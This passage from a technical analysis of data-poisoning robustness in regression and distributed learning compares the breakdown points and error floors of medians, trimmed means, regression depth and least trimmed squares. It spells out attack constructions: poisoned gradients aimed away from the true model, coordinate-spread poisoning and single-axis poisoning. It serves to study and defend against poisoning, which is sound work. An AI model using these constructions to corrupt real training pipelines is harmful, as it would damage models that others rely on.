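where w is a weight that depends on the features, σ is the scale of the noise and ψ is a function that limits large residuals. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) gives Schweppe's weight as one divided by the length of x after a linear transformation. With no transformation, σ = 1 and a ψ that cuts off at Δ, the left-hand side is the sum of the clipped gradients. If ψ keeps only the sign of the residual, the left-hand side is U, and the solution minimises L.

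*Min-Max Bias Robust Regression* (Martin, Yohai and Zamar, 1989) proves that, in the limit of large samples, the sign version has the smallest worst-case bias of the generalised M-estimators considered. The paper also reports that the sign version's breakdown point falls to zero as the number of features grows.

Maronna, Bustos and Yohai had already shown that decline in 1979, according to *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008), for generalised M-estimators with a monotone ψ, one that never decreases as the residual grows. Clipping and taking signs are both monotone. Yu and colleagues put the limit for the Mallows and Schweppe forms at 1/(d + 1). For normally distributed features, Maronna and Yohai (1991) found in *The breakdown point of simultaneous general M estimates of regression and scale* that the breakdown point was generally much lower when both the weights and the noise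 scale had to be estimated from the same data than when either was known.

### Why the classical limit is 1/d and not 1/√d

For 10,000 parameters, the classical limit is 0.01%, or about 100 poisoned points per million. The calculation for isotropic features gives 8,040 per million. The gap exists mainly because the classical estimators work without information about how the features are spread.

The length of a feature vector is meaningful only if the features are on comparable scales. Classical generalised M-estimators therefore first estimate a scatter matrix, which describes how far the features spread in each direction, and use it to rescale them. Dümbgen and Tyler's *On the Breakdown Properties of Some Multivariate M-Functionals* notes that Martin and colleagues used Tyler's scatter estimate for this purpose. The paper proves that this estimate has a breakdown point of 1/d, the highest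 possible for a scatter M-estimate.

Tyler's estimate requires a linear rescaling after which the feature vectors, once scaled to length 1, have the same average squared component in every direction. These averages sum to 1 across d perpendicular directions, so each must be 1/d. If the attacker places more than a fraction 1/d of the points on one line through the origin, they stay on a single line after any linear rescaling. The average squared component along that line then exceeds 1/d, so no rescaling meets the requirement.

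Tyler's 1986 technical report, *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (2014), shows that when the points on the line are also far from the centre, related estimates of the spread along the line can grow without limit while remaining bounded in the other directions. Rescaling by such an estimate shrinks the clean features along the attacker's line until they carry almost no information about the corresponding parameter. The poisoned points can then control that parameter. The isotropic calculation omits this step because it assumes the features are already correctly scaled.

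Spreading out the poisoned features makes them much less effective here, just as it does against the geometric median. Tyler finds that some scatter M-estimates have breakdown points close to 1/2 when there is no coplanar contamination, meaning contamination that lies in a plane through the centre. Dümbgen and Tyler give a more precise result for Tyler's estimate, whose breakdown point rises to k/d if the poison doesn't concentrate near any subspace with fewer than k dimensions.

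Some clean datasets also limit the tolerable fraction of corrupted examples to order 1/d, even when the scaling is known. Suppose each example belongs to one of d equally large groups and each parameter is the average label of one group. Only N/d examples then carry information about any one parameter. Mizera and Müller show that in such a design, an attacker who corrupts the labels of about N/(2d) examples can break any estimator whose estimate shifts by the matching amount when a linear function of the features is added to the labels. Isotropic features avoid this limit because every example carries a little information about every parameter.

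### Estimators that avoid the decline

The decline comes from the monotone ψ (the slope of the loss), which keeps a poisoned point's pull on the current model at full strength however badly the model fits that point. With a redescending ψ, the pull fades towards zero as the residual r grows. For example, the Cauchy loss, log(1 + r²), has slope 2r/(1 + r²), which is largest at r = 1 and then shrinks.

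*Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators* (He, Simpson and Wang, 2000) proves that generalised M-estimators with suitable redescending functions have a positive breakdown point that doesn't depend on the dimension. The Cauchy version reaches the maximum of 1/2.

A redescending loss is not convex, so it can have many local minima, and the guarantee may not hold at all of them. Mizera and Müller warn that the global minimum can stay stable under almost 50% contamination while another solution of the same equations goes to infinity after a change to a single label. Gradient descent finds a nearby minimum, which may not be the global one.

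S-estimators also reach a breakdown point of 1/2. They choose the model whose residuals have the smallest spread, measured in a way that large residuals can't dominate. But Yu and colleagues give the efficiency of a common version as 29%, which means that on clean data with normal noise it needs about 3.4 times as many points as least squares for the same precision. Two related methods have efficiencies of 37%, for the one that minimises the median of the squared residuals, and 8%, for the one that minimises a trimmed sum of them.

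MM-estimators recover most of this lost efficiency. They start from a fit with a high breakdown point, such as an S-estimate, use it to estimate the noise scale, and then improve the fit with a redescending M-estimator. The final fit has at least the breakdown point of the starting fit, and its efficiency can reach 95%. Yu and colleagues recommend 85%, because the more efficient versions are more sensitive to outliers.

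Everything then depends on finding a good starting fit, which is expensive in high dimension. The usual method draws d points at random, fits them exactly, scores the resulting model on the whole dataset, and repeats. It needs at least one draw with no poisoned points, and a single draw has a chance of (1 − ε)^d of being clean. With 1% poison:

| Parameters d | Chance that a draw is clean | Draws needed on average |
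|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁴³ |

*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* mentions a faster algorithm for S-estimators, published by Salibian-Barrera and Yohai in 2006. It improves each candidate fit with a few quick local steps, but it still starts from random subsets. Scatter estimation involves the same trade-off. Dümbgen and Tyler say that every high-breakdown scatter estimate they know of is computationally intensive, with approximate algorithms that are feasible only in low dimension. But the M-estimates that break down at 1/d solve convex problems, and a computer can find them even when d is very large.

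## Do coordinate-wise medians and trimmed means do better?

The coordinate-wise median does better against some attackers. An attacker who wants to change one parameter and leave the rest correct needs about as many poisoned points as there are clean ones. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model needs about H/√d poisoned points, as with the geometric median. The trimmed mean did worse in Hoang's experiments, where two poisoned gradients badly damaged a linear regression trained on 5,000 clean points.

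### Hostile machines and poisoned data

Both rules come from distributed training. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed gradient descent with each rule when a fraction ε of the machines may send anything. If each machine holds b examples and the total is N, no method can guarantee an error below the order of ε/√b + 1/√N. For strongly convex losses, the trimmed mean attains this rate, and the median's rate has an extra term of 1/b.

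These rates leave out d, and Yin and colleagues say that their dependence on d may not be optimal. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) writes it out. Up to constants and logarithms, the error in the gradient is at most

median: ε√(d/b) + d/√N + √d/b

trimmed mean: εd/√b + d/√N.

With poisoned data, each example counts as its own machine, so b = 1 and the last term for the median is √d, however large N is. This term comes from the gap between the median and the mean of a skewed distribution. The gap shrinks when each machine averages many examples first.

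Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that hostile gradients and poisoned data are equivalent when a penalty keeps each user's personal model close to a shared one. In this setting, an attacker can drive the shared model to a target with gradients that converge if and only if some poisoned dataset brings it as close to the target as desired. The theorem requires convex losses and a constant learning rate. It also requires that enough honest data recover a user's preferred model whatever fixed data the other users supply, which is true for linear and logistic regression.

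The proof converts a gradient attack into a data-poisoning attack. Suppose the attacker's gradients converge to g and the shared model converges to t. If the penalty is λ times the squared distance between the shared and personal models, a personal model fixed at t − g/(2λ) gives the shared model gradient g. The attacker then uses that personal model to label enough examples for training to learn it.

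In linear regression a single example is enough, but its features grow in proportion to the number of users and its label grows with the square of that number. The attacker can avoid such an obvious outlier by spreading the attack over many examples of ordinary size. In a test on the MNIST handwritten digits, 2,000 crafted examples among 60,000 honest ones were effective at making the model read each digit as the next one up. When the penalty used the distance instead of its square, which makes the shared model behave more like a geometric median, the corresponding gradient attack failed.

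The equivalence covers where training ends, but *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) shows that it does not extend to stability, which is how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest example changes. With P hostile machines and H honest ones, poisoned data adds instability of order P/H, while arbitrary gradients add instability of at least order √(P/(H − P)) when a third or more of the machines are hostile. The proof uses machines that monitor training and change their behaviour as soon as one honest example differs, which fixed data cannot do.

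### The price of working one coordinate at a time

The weakness of these rules is easiest to see in the simpler task of estimating the centre of a d-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. In one coordinate, suppose a fraction ε of the points is poisoned and all of them lie above the median m. Half of all points must lie below m, so

(1 − ε) × (share of clean points below m) = 1/2.

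Near the centre the normal density is about 0.4, so the share of clean points below m is about 0.5 + 0.4m. This gives m ≈ 1.25ε. A poisoned point that is high in every coordinate shifts all d medians at once, and by Pythagoras the whole vector moves by

1.25ε√d.

At ε = 1% and d = 10,000, an attacker who only adds points can move the coordinate-wise median 1.25 standard deviations in Euclidean distance. Under strong contamination, the attacker can also delete clean points, and removing points from below the median moves it twice as far.

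The trimmed mean does worse in this example. Suppose it discards the highest and lowest 1% of values in each coordinate. If the poisoned values are all extremely high, it removes them, but also the lowest 1%, which are all clean. This shifts each coordinate of the estimate by about 0.027 and the whole vector by 2.7.

Heavier tails make both rules worse. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) gives a worst-case error of order √(εd) when the clean data is assumed only to have bounded variance. This error is 10 in the same example. A distribution with variance 1 can have a fraction ε of its points at distance 1/√ε, and these rare points alone move the mean by √ε. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that coordinate-wise rules cannot avoid this error, although spectral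 rules, which examine all directions together, remove the factor of √d.

In one dimension, the trimmed mean is fast and attains the optimal rate, as Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) point out in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*. In higher dimensions, a coordinate-wise rule is vulnerable because it treats each coordinate separately. An attacker can draw points from the clean distribution and make all their coordinates positive. Each poisoned point then has an ordinary length and ordinary values, but nearly all of those values lie above the median. With 10,000 coordinates, a poisoned point's values add up to about 8,000, while a clean point's typically add up to about 100 in absolute value, but neither the median nor the trimmed mean computes these sums. *RoPoLL* (2026), which combines scores from panels of language models, gives a similar example in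 which every corrupted score is within the normal range of 0 to 5.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) derives a √d factor for the coordinate-wise median and contrasts it with the geometric median, whose factor does not depend on d. For single-example gradients, this advantage is smaller than it seems because the geometric median's factor multiplies the spread of the clean gradients, which grows like √d.

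### From a shifted gradient to a ruined model

The same penalty applies to the gradients of a regression. Assume standard normal features, noiseless labels, many more clean points than parameters, and a model at distance r from the true one. The average clean gradient has length r, and each coordinate has a standard deviation of about r across the clean points. If these coordinates were normally distributed, poison could shift each median by 1.25εr and the whole vector by 1.25εr√d. The shift exceeds the average gradient once d is above 0.64/ε², or 6,400 parameters at ε = 1%. Both the shift and the average gradient grow in proportion to r, so this threshold is the same however far the model is from the true one.

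The coordinates are in fact products of two normal variables, the residual and a feature, but it is possible to replace the approximation with a count of signs. (This calculation is not in Hoang's paper.) For a given parameter, let q be the size of its error divided by r. The clean gradients that push the parameter towards its true value outnumber those that push it away by an average of

(2/π) arcsin(q) × H.

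If P poisoned points fit a target exactly, their gradients at that target are zero. They keep the coordinate-wise median gradient at zero if, in every coordinate, P is at least the difference between the numbers of positive and negative clean gradients.

The number of points the attacker needs depends on the direction of the target. If the target differs from the true model equally in all parameters, q is 1/√d and the average excess is 0.64H/√d. With a million clean points and 10,000 parameters, this is about 6,400. The excess varies by about 1,000 between coordinates, so the attacker needs about 10,200 points to hold all of them, compared with 8,040 for the geometric median. A target in a random direction has a few parameters with unusually large errors, which raises the number to about 26,000. If the target differs in only one parameter, q is 1 and the attacker needs a million points.

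This is why Hoang's theorem does not extend to coordinate-wise rules. Hoang remarks that, under these rules, an attacker cannot in general place the model wherever they choose, particularly when the true model lies along one coordinate axis and training is in effect one-dimensional. The attacker can still push the model arbitrarily far in directions that spread the error evenly across coordinates. With plentiful clean data, this attack becomes possible once the number of parameters d exceeds about 0.41H²/P², or 4,050 with one poisoned point per hundred clean ones.

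The same excess determines the outcome of signSGD with majority vote, a training method in which each machine sends only the sign of each coordinate. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) calculates how many hostile machines the method tolerates, but leaves its loss of robustness in very high dimensions to future work.

### Hoang's simulations

Hoang tested both coordinate-wise rules on synthetic data with 5,000 clean points and standard normal features. The linear regression data had 5,000 features and the logistic regression data had 1,000. The true coefficient of feature k decayed as 1/√k, and each model used only the first d features. Hoang averaged the results over ten random seeds.

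At every step, each poisoned gradient was 1,000 times the vector from the current model to the true one. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this pushes the model away from the truth. For linear regression, the error is the sum of the squared coefficients left out and the squared distance between the trained and true values of the rest, up to a factor of one half. (Hoang's text has all the squared coefficients in the first part, which does not fit the paper's own figure for an untrained model.)

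In all cases the error first fell as the model grew, because a larger model could use more of the signal, and then rose until the trained model was worse than one with all weights at zero. The best model size shrank as the number of poisoned gradients grew. Two poisoned gradients among 5,002 seriously harmed linear regression with the trimmed mean. The coordinate-wise median was more resilient, but less than 1% poison still badly harmed it, for example in logistic regression with 1,000 parameters.

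Some of the error had other causes. Logistic regression overfitted even without poison. The coordinate-wise median also left an error on clean data, which Hoang attributes to the difference between a median and a mean. Only linear regression with the trimmed mean reached zero error on clean data, and it did so using all 5,000 features.

The harm from two gradients is surprising, because d is at most 5,000 and H²/P² is 6.25 million. Hoang concludes that the regime where d is far below H²/P² is "far from safe". A likely reason is the shortage of clean points per parameter. With 5,000 clean points, the variance of the features in their weakest direction is about

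v = (1 − √(d/5,000))²,

which is 0.31 for 1,000 parameters, 0.011 for 4,000 and almost zero for 5,000. If the model is off by r in that direction, the clean data pulls it back with a gradient of length only vr.

Suppose the trimmed mean discards the P highest and P lowest values of each coordinate, as Yin and colleagues define it. Trimming two extreme poisoned values then also removes the two most extreme clean values on the other side of each coordinate. This shifts the whole gradient by roughly 0.0027√(vd) r. With 4,000 parameters, the shift is 0.018r and the clean pull is only 0.011r, so the attack succeeds. With 1,000 parameters, the shift is 0.047r and the clean pull is 0.31r, so the attack should fail. If this explanation is right, two poisoned gradients would have almost no effect on a model of any of these sizes trained on a million clean points.

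*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also finds that the amount of data per parameter matters, though in a different setting. In regression without regularisation, the harm from poisoning a small fraction of the data follows different scaling laws depending on whether the number of parameters per data point stays fixed or goes to zero.

### Images

Hoang's second set of experiments used MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, each with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. The model was a two-layer neural network whose first layer was random and not trained. This layer multiplied each image by d random vectors and passed each result through an S-shaped function. The second layer was a linear classifier trained on the d outputs, with 10d parameters for the ten classes.

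Training used the trimmed mean on batches of 1,000 images, with as few as one poisoned gradient per batch, again pushing towards higher error. On both collections, the error on held-out images fell and then rose as the model grew. The largest models did very poorly, although the poisoned share never exceeded 1%.

Hoang describes one poisoned gradient per batch as 60 poisoned inputs in the whole training set. But if 60 fixed images were batched at random, about 37% of batches would contain none of them, and others would contain two or more.

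### Gradients that no fixed dataset supplies

Both sets of experiments attack the gradients directly. Hoang justifies this with a gradient inversion lemma, but the data point it supplies has the desired gradient at only one model. As training changes the model, that point's gradient remains a multiple of its feature vector, while the simulated attack re-aims its gradient at the true model at every step.

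Hoang reports that all the synthetic runs converged. For linear regression, gradient inversion then gives data points that make the final model stationary, but this does not show that training on those points would reach that model. Farhadkhani and colleagues' theorem does not show this either, because it applies to users with personal models and enough data to train them, whereas Hoang's rules combine the gradients of single examples.

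Fixed poisoned points can probably do much of the same damage to the coordinate-wise median. The attack on the geometric median, which uses many copies of one data point to move the model straight to the target, carries over in part. When the clean excess is well below P in every coordinate, the median nearly equals the copies' gradient, and the model moves towards the target. Early in training, the largest coefficients may have too large an excess for this to work. A simulation with fixed poisoned points would settle the question, but none of the newer papers above includes one.

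The experiments also use one attack of one strength, so a better attack could do more harm than the curves show.

### Training on fewer features

Hoang proposes dimension reduction as a defence: training on d chosen features and ignoring the rest. The attacker can then use only d-dimensional vectors, which Hoang describes as a smaller attack surface. However, the model can no longer use the signal in the discarded features.

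For the coordinate-wise median, the sign count gives the size of this trade-off under Hoang's gradient attack when clean data is plentiful. The discarded features act as label noise with variance ν². The attack increases each parameter's error until the clean excess equals P, and the total squared error then settles at

ν² / (1 − d s²), with s = sin(πP/(2H)).

If d s² reaches 1, the error grows without limit. With Hoang's 5,000 coefficients, the best choices are:

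| Poisoned points per 100 clean | Features to keep | Label variance lost with the discarded features | Total unexplained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,250 | 9% | 20% |
| 2 | 255 | 33% | 44% |
| 5 | 26 | 58% | 69% |
| 10 | 5 | 75% | 85% |

The full model is best when less than about 0.9% of the points are poisoned, because its labels have no noise and the error goes to zero. Just above that threshold, it fails completely.

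In this calculation, the best number of features falls much faster than (H/P)². Going from 1 to 10 poisoned points per hundred divides the best number by 450 but (H/P)² by only 100. Hoang conjectures from the experiments that the best number is closely connected to H/P. The difference may come from the simulations' 5,000 clean points, which are too few for the larger models even without the √d penalty.

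The figures also assume that the designer knows which features matter most. Hoang's simulations make the same assumption by keeping the first d features. If the designer chose 255 of the 5,000 features at random, those features would explain only about 5% of the label variance instead of 67%. Ranking the features by their usefulness in the training data would require a ranking method that itself resists poisoned points.

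## How many clean samples does the best possible estimator need?

When the features are normally distributed, the best possible estimator needs a constant multiple of d points to keep its error bounded, and about d/ε² points to reach the lowest possible error. The attacker no longer gains the factor of √d that helps against the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median. These figures ignore computing time, and the known polynomial-time algorithms need more data or have a larger error.

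The optimal error is of order

σ(√(d/N) + ε),

where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise. Error here means the root-mean-square difference between the fitted and true models' predictions on new clean examples. If the features have variance 1 in every direction, it equals the distance between the two parameter vectors. Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, proves that one estimator attains this rate under Huber contamination, provided that d/N and ε are small enough. The trainer doesn't need to know the covariance of the features.

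### Sampling error and a floor

The first term, σ√(d/N), is the ordinary error of a regression without poison. With isotropic features, noise gives each of the d estimated weights a variance of about σ²/N, and by Pythagoras the whole vector is off by about σ√(d/N). This term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second term, σε, doesn't. For 10,000 parameters and 1% poison, ignoring constants:

| Points N | Points per parameter | Sampling error | Error from poison |
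|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.32σ | 0.01σ |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.1σ | 0.01σ |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01σ | 0.01σ |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 0.001σ | 0.01σ |

The sampling error equals the error from poison when d/N = ε², which takes N = d/ε² points, here 100 million. Keeping the error bounded takes far fewer. With 100 points per parameter, the sampling error is about 0.1σ for any number of parameters, and the error from poison doesn't depend on d.

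Gao points out that poisoned points don't change the order of the error until there are about √(Nd) of them. With N = 1,000,000 points and d = 10,000 parameters, that is 100,000 points, or 10% of the data. This threshold grows with d only because a model with more parameters already has a larger sampling error.

Fewer points are enough if most of the true weights are zero. With s nonzero weights, Gao's bound replaces d by s ln(ed/s), even if the trainer doesn't know which weights are nonzero. For 100 nonzero weights among 10,000, reaching the floor takes about 5.6 million points instead of 100 million.

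Adding data can also increase the error if the new data contains more poison. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) studies datasets in which each point has its own known probability of being corrupt. Its estimator discards every point whose probability exceeds some threshold t. For noise of variance 1, the squared error is of order d/(number of points kept) + t². If a trainer has a million nearly clean points for 10,000 parameters, the error is about 0.1. Adding 100 million points with 5% poison halves the error, but adding 100 million with 20% poison doubles it, so the trainer should discard the points with 20% poison.

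### Why no estimator gets below the floor

The proof considers two models, θ₁ and θ₂, and shows that an attacker can make their data identical. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probability densities of clean examples under each model. If θ₁ is true, the attacker draws poisoned points from the region where p₂ is larger than p₁, with density proportional to p₂ − p₁. If θ₂ is true, the attacker does the reverse. When the attacker has just enough points to fill the gap, the training data has density

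(1 − ε) × max(p₁, p₂)

in both cases. No amount of data then reveals which model is true.

The size of the gap is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event. The attack works whenever this distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) gives the resulting lower bound for any statistical model. Up to constants, the error is at least the larger of the error without poison and the greatest separation between two models that an attacker can make indistinguishable in this way.

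For regression with normal features and noise, a direct calculation gives the constant. Two models at distance r have the same features, and their labels at a feature vector x are normal with centres x·(θ₁ − θ₂) apart. Averaging over x gives a total variation distance of

(2/π) arctan(r/(2σ)),

which is close to r/(πσ) when r is small. The attacker can therefore confuse two models at distance

r = 2σ tan(πε/(2(1 − ε))),

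or about πσε. With 1% poison this is 0.032σ. Every estimate is at least half that distance from one of the two models, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.016σ. The limit is 0.18σ with 10% poison and σ with a third, and it grows without bound as ε approaches one half.

The lower limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because the two models differ in only one direction. It is proportional to σ. Without label noise, two different models almost never give the same label to the same features, so their data distributions don't overlap and the lower limit is zero.

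### From two models to all of them

Chen, Gao and Ren also show that a simple test can tell two models apart once their total variation distance exceeds 2ε. The test takes the region where p₁ is larger than p₂, counts the share of the data in it, and picks the model that predicts a share closer to this count. For two regressions with normal noise, the region contains the examples whose labels are closer to θ₁'s prediction than to θ₂'s. If the total variation distance is D, the test's two error probabilities sum to at most

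4 exp(−N(D − 2ε)²/2).

With 1% poison, two models 0.1σ apart have D = 0.032, and 100,000 points reduce this bound to 0.4%, regardless of the number of parameters.

The number of parameters, d, matters because an estimator has to choose among many models. Chen, Gao and Ren cover the parameter space with a fine grid, run the test on every pair of grid points, and select the point favored most often. The size of the grid grows exponentially with d. For models separated by several multiples of σε, the chance of an error in one test shrinks exponentially with Nε². An error anywhere on the grid is therefore unlikely once Nε² exceeds a constant multiple of d, which gives the condition N = d/ε². This method requires a known limit on the size of the true weights, which Gao's estimator does not need.

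### Regression depth

Gao's estimator uses regression depth, which Rousseeuw and Hubert introduced in 1999. For a model θ and a direction u, count the share of points with

(u·x)(y − θ·x) ≥ 0.

Ignoring ties, the depth of a model θ is the smallest share of points, over all directions u, that the model would fit better after a small move in direction u. The estimator picks the model with the greatest depth.

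On plenty of clean data, any small move away from the true model improves the fit for half of the points and worsens it for the other half, so the true model has depth 1/2. At a model a distance r from the truth, a move directly away from the truth improves the fit for a smaller share. For normal features and noise, that share is

1/2 − (1/π) arctan(r/σ).

A model at distance σ therefore has depth 1/4.

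Gao's proof that the deepest model is close to the true one has three steps:

1. The P poisoned points can change each count by at most P. On the clean points alone, the depth of the chosen model is therefore at most P/H below that of the true model.
2. On a random clean sample, the shares for all models and all directions are within order √(d/H) of their expected values at the same time. Gao proves this by bounding the VC dimension of the sets being counted, which is the largest number of points that such sets can divide in every possible way. Here it is at most 8(3d + 1).
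3. A model with expected depth close to 1/2 must be close to the true model, by the formula above.

Combining the steps, with C an unspecified constant, gives

error ≤ σ tan(π(P/H + C√(d/H))).

The tangent bound is tighter than the published one because Gao bounds the last step more loosely. With 1% poison and plentiful data, the error is at most 0.032σ, twice the lower bound that applies to every estimator. The tangent bound is finite only while P is less than H/2, meaning that less than a third of the data is poisoned.

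Gao proves the result for Huber contamination, but the counting in the first step also covers an attacker who replaces points after seeing them. Replacing a fraction ε of the points changes each share by at most ε, both at the chosen model and at the true one. The difference in depth is therefore at most 2ε, so the error limit for 1% poison roughly doubles to 0.063σ. Gao also extends the theorem from normal noise to symmetric noise whose density is not too small near zero.

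The coordinate-wise median fails because it checks only d directions, and an attacker can spread the damage evenly across them. Depth avoids this by checking every direction. A similar problem arises when each example has m labels and the trainer fits a separate model to each label. Gao shows that separate depth estimates have an error floor of order σε√m, compared with σε when the trainer estimates all the weights together, which is a factor of 10 for 100 labels.

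Checking every direction also makes the method take exponential time. The share for a direction u changes only when u crosses one of the N planes perpendicular to the feature vectors. Between crossings its gradient is zero, so gradient methods don't help. The planes divide the directions into 524,288 regions for 20 points and 10 parameters, and into 550 billion for 40 points and 20 parameters. A direct search visits every region to find the depth of one model, and the estimator must then find the deepest model.

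### The limit on the breakdown point

Gao notes that an estimator with near-optimal error must also have a high breakdown point, but a high breakdown point doesn't guarantee a small error. Rousseeuw showed that for points in general position, the breakdown point is at most (⌊(N − d)/2⌋ + 1)/N, so an estimator can withstand P poisoned points only if H is at least P + d. This limit becomes important when N is not much larger than d.

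The ceiling applies to regression-equivariant estimators, which move by exactly b when someone adds x·b to every label. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, give a general proof, which for regression works as follows:

1. Choose a direction v perpendicular to d − 1 of the feature vectors. Adding K(x·v) to a label, for a large number K, has no effect on those d − 1 examples.
2. Divide the other N − d + 1 examples into two halves. In dataset A, add K(x·v) to the labels of the first half. In dataset B, subtract K(x·v) from the labels of the second half.
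3. Subtracting K(x·v) from every label in A gives B, so the estimates from A and B differ by exactly Kv.
4. At least one of them must then be K‖v‖/2 or more from the estimate on the original data. K can be as large as the attacker likes.

Each dataset differs from the original in about (N − d + 1)/2 examples, which gives the upper bound. The proof allows for label noise, and the attacker changes only labels.

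Estimators that are not equivariant can exceed the ceiling on the breakdown point without being much safer. Davies and Gather consider least squares with one weight, where the estimate is cut off at −N and N for N data points. Its breakdown point is 1 because the estimate can never leave that range, and on clean data it still converges to the true weight. But with a million points, a single poisoned one can move the estimate to a million.

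### Least trimmed squares

Least trimmed squares reaches the ceiling. It chooses the model with the smallest sum of squared residuals over its h best-fitting points, and ignores the other N − h. It is regression equivariant, as *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) confirms, so it cannot do better than the ceiling. Zuo and Zuo (2022), in *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression*, give the best choice of h, which they take from a 1987 book by Rousseeuw and Leroy:

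h = ⌊N/2⌋ + ⌊(d + 1)/2⌋,

or about (N + d)/2.

This choice balances two requirements. First, at least h points must be clean, so P can be at most N − h. The true model's sum of squares then doesn't depend on the poison. Second, any h points must include at least d clean ones, so P can be at most h − d. In general position, d clean points determine a model, so any model far enough from the true one must have a large residual on at least one of them. Its sum of squares then exceeds the true model's, and the estimator doesn't select it. The two limits on P are equal at h = (N + d)/2, where both are (N − d)/2.

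A common description of the method is that it keeps the best-fitting half of the data. This works when d is small, but fails when N is close to 2d:

| Points per parameter, N/d | Share kept by the best h | Poison withstood with the best h | Poison withstood when keeping half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 45% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 95% | 4.5% | 0% |

At N = 2d, half of the data is only d points, and for any d points there is a model that fits them exactly. Zuo and Zuo's estimator, which trims residuals far from their median, has a breakdown point of (⌊N/2⌋ − d + 2)/N for two or more parameters. This approaches 50% as N grows with d fixed, but falls towards zero as N approaches 2d. They say that keeping the best h points instead would raise the breakdown point to the ceiling.

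Penalizing large weights removes the second requirement, but the estimator is then no longer equivariant. *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* (2013) proves that an estimator with such a penalty has a breakdown point of (N − h + 1)/N. The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula, so the result also covers models with more parameters than points.

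An estimator that avoids breakdown can still be very inaccurate when N is close to d. The argument for least trimmed squares relies on the least informative set of d clean points, and some sets of d feature vectors nearly lie in a plane. A model can then fit all d points well and still be very far from the truth. With 1.1 points per parameter and 4% poison, the error is finite but could be enormous. The theorems guarantee an error of order σ only when N is a sufficiently large multiple of d.

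### When each example informs only one weight

The floor of order σε also depends on the features. Suppose each clean feature vector lies on a randomly chosen coordinate axis and has length √d and a random sign. These features have variance 1 in every direction, like standard normal ones, but only about H/d clean examples carry information about a given weight. Up to scale and sign, this is the earlier design, in which each group of examples, such as those from one postcode, has its own weight.

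If two models differ in a single weight, by any amount, their data distributions differ only on the axis for that weight. That axis holds a fraction 1/d of the clean examples, so the total variation distance is at most 1/d. By the two-model argument, an attacker with H/d poisoned points can make the two models indistinguishable. The attacker places the points on that axis and labels them using the false model, with the same noise as in the clean data. The trainer then sees two equally large groups of examples on the axis and can't tell which is clean.

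With 10,000 parameters, this takes 100 poisoned points per million clean ones. No estimator, equivariant or not, can recover the weight, however large the dataset. An attacker who sees the data first can pick the axis with the fewest clean examples, typically about 65.

Adil and colleagues note that robust regression needs a stronger assumption than bounded covariance, and this example shows why. Normal features satisfy it because x·v is rarely close to zero for any fixed direction v, so nearly every example helps to distinguish two models. The limit for equivariant estimators that Mizera and Müller use covers both kinds of features. The breakdown point is at most

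⌊(N − M + 1)/2⌋/N,

where M is the largest number of feature vectors that lie in a plane through the origin. In general position M is d − 1, which gives Rousseeuw's ceiling. In the axis example M is about N − N/d, which gives about 1/(2d). That is half the fraction in the two-model argument, because an attacker who replaces points also removes clean ones.

### Attacks aimed at one prediction

The optimal error is an average over test examples, and an attacker who targets one test example can do more damage there. Suppose the features are normal and the attacker knows the test features x. The attacker can choose two models that differ along x, and 1% poison can make them indistinguishable even when they are 0.032σ apart. The length of x is about √d, so with 10,000 parameters the models' predictions at x differ by 3.2σ, and any estimator must be wrong by at least 1.6σ under one of them. To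 keep the error at a known test point fixed as d grows, the poisoned fraction must shrink as 1/√d.

Less favourable data makes this worse. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies two-label classification when the attacker sees the training data and the test example and can change a fraction ε of the training examples. Excess error is the learner's error rate minus that of the best classifier in a given class. If the class has VC dimension d, the lowest achievable excess error is of order √(dε), up to logarithms. Linear classifiers with d weights have VC dimension d, so the fraction of poisoned examples they can tolerate for a given excess error shrinks as 1/d. With 10,000 weights, keeping the excess error below 10% allows only about one poisoned example per million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

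The lower bound starts from a learner that sees many tosses of one coin and must predict another toss. Without poison, a good learner must almost always predict heads if the chance of heads is somewhat above 1/2 + √ε, and tails if it is somewhat below 1/2 − √ε. Its chance of predicting heads therefore changes by a constant amount over a range of width 2√ε, so somewhere in that range, a shift of order ε in the coin's apparent bias must change the prediction with probability of order √ε. The attacker sees the test toss and shifts the data in the harmful direction.

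With d different coins, each one accounts for only 1/d of the training data. The attacker spends the whole budget on the coin in the test example and corrupts a fraction dε of its tosses, which gives √(dε). This is the same concentration of effort as in the axis example. (The full proof also draws the biases at random, so that the other coins reveal nothing about the one being tested.)

More data doesn't remove this error. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learning method there is a fixed distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of order √(dε) at infinitely many sample sizes. Their upper bound uses a learner that picks a classifier at random, favouring those with low training error. Randomness is necessary because an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%, even with a poisoned fraction of order 1/√N (Hanneke and colleagues, 2022).

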